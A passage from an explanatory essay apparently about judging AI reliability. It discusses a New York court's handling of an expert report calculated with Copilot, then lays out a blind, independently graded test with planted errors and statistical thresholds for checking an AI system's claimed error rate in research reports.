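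The court also asked Copilot whether it was accurate and whether it was reliable. Copilot answered the question about reliability with "You bet" and advised checking critical matters with experts. When asked whether its calculations were reliable enough for use in court, Copilot recommended that experts verify them. The judge concluded that Copilot's developers recognised the need for human supervision.

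That may be a sound conclusion about the developers, who probably wanted Copilot to give this advice. But like ChatGPT's assurances to Schwartz, Copilot's answers are weak evidence about its accuracy.

A better reason for the court's ruling was that nobody had offered any evidence that Copilot was reliable, either in general or for this calculation. New York courts require expert methods to be generally accepted in their field. Ranson said that using AI to draft expert reports was generally accepted in his, but he couldn't name a publication that confirmed it. The judge contrasted this with an earlier case about DNA software, in which experts had explained the mathematics and cited peer-reviewed studies.

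The court held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they introduce it, and that such evidence should go through a hearing on whether the method is generally accepted. The ruling on AI didn't decide the case, because the judge had already found Ranson's calculations unreliable for other reasons, such as starting the losses more than three years too early. *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, questions the need for a special rule about AI, since experts already have to explain their methods and a reminder to "show their work" would have been enough.

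### Turning a showcase into a test

Suppose a developer posts a 40-page report on whether heat pumps would save money for owners of old apartment blocks, and says its AI system wrote the report from a one-sentence request. Several economists praise it. The report may be excellent, but readers don't know how many others the system wrote or what went wrong in them. The developer wants to claim that fewer than 10% of the system's research reports contain a serious error.

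To test whether an AI system writes reliable research reports, an outside organisation could collect requests that clients sent to several research firms in the past three months. It would draw 100 at random, with no more than one from each client, to reduce the chance that the same mistake affects many reports. The system's reports could then be compared with the confidential ones that the firms' analysts have already written on these requests, which the system can't have seen.

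The testers would use the system through an ordinary customer account. They would give it each request once, with no further help, and keep whatever it produced. Failing to produce a report would count as a serious error. The testers would publish in advance what else counted as one, such as a false claim, a misused source or a faulty calculation that changes the answer to the client's question. The test wouldn't measure whether the reports were original or wise.

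Forty experts who work for neither the developer nor the research firms would do the grading. For each request, two of them would read the system's report and an analyst's report, in the same format and in random order. A third would settle any disagreement. Graders might still recognise the AI's style, so the testers should ask them to guess who wrote each report. If most of the guesses are right, the grading wasn't really blind.

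Graders could use AI to search for possible errors in both sets of reports, as long as they confirmed each error themselves. They couldn't count an AI's approval as a reason to pass a report.

The testers would also add 20 reports with a known serious error, to find out how many the graders miss. Each expert would then read 11 reports. At five hours a report, the grading would take 2,200 hours in total.

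A test with 30 reports would take much less work, and 30 reports without a serious error would also support a serious-error rate below 10%. But a system with a true rate of 3% would pass that test only 40% of the time. The same system would pass a test with 100 reports about 82% of the time, because the result would still support the claim with as many as four serious errors.

| AI reports with a serious error, out of 100 | What the developer could conclude |
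|---|---|
| 0 | The true rate is probably below 3%, which is better than it claimed |
| 1 to 4 | The true rate is probably below 10%, as it claimed |
| 5 to 15 | The test neither supports the claim nor refutes it |
| 16 or more | The true rate is probably above 10%, so the claim is false |

The figures in the table are correct only if graders catch every serious error. If they catch only 10 of the 20 planted errors, the true rate could be about twice what they observe. Even finding four errors in 100 reports would then be compatible with a true rate of about 18%, so the developer couldn't make its claim.

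All these conclusions apply to one version of the system and to requests like those the firms receive.

The comparison with analysts could still be useful if the main result is unclear. Only requests on which exactly one of the two reports has a serious error can show whether the AI or the analysts make fewer. Suppose there are 15 of these. If the AI's report is the sound one in 12, the developer could claim that its system makes fewer serious errors than these analysts, because chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. A split of nine to six in the AI's favor wouldn't support that claim, because chance would produce one at least that uneven about 61% of the time.
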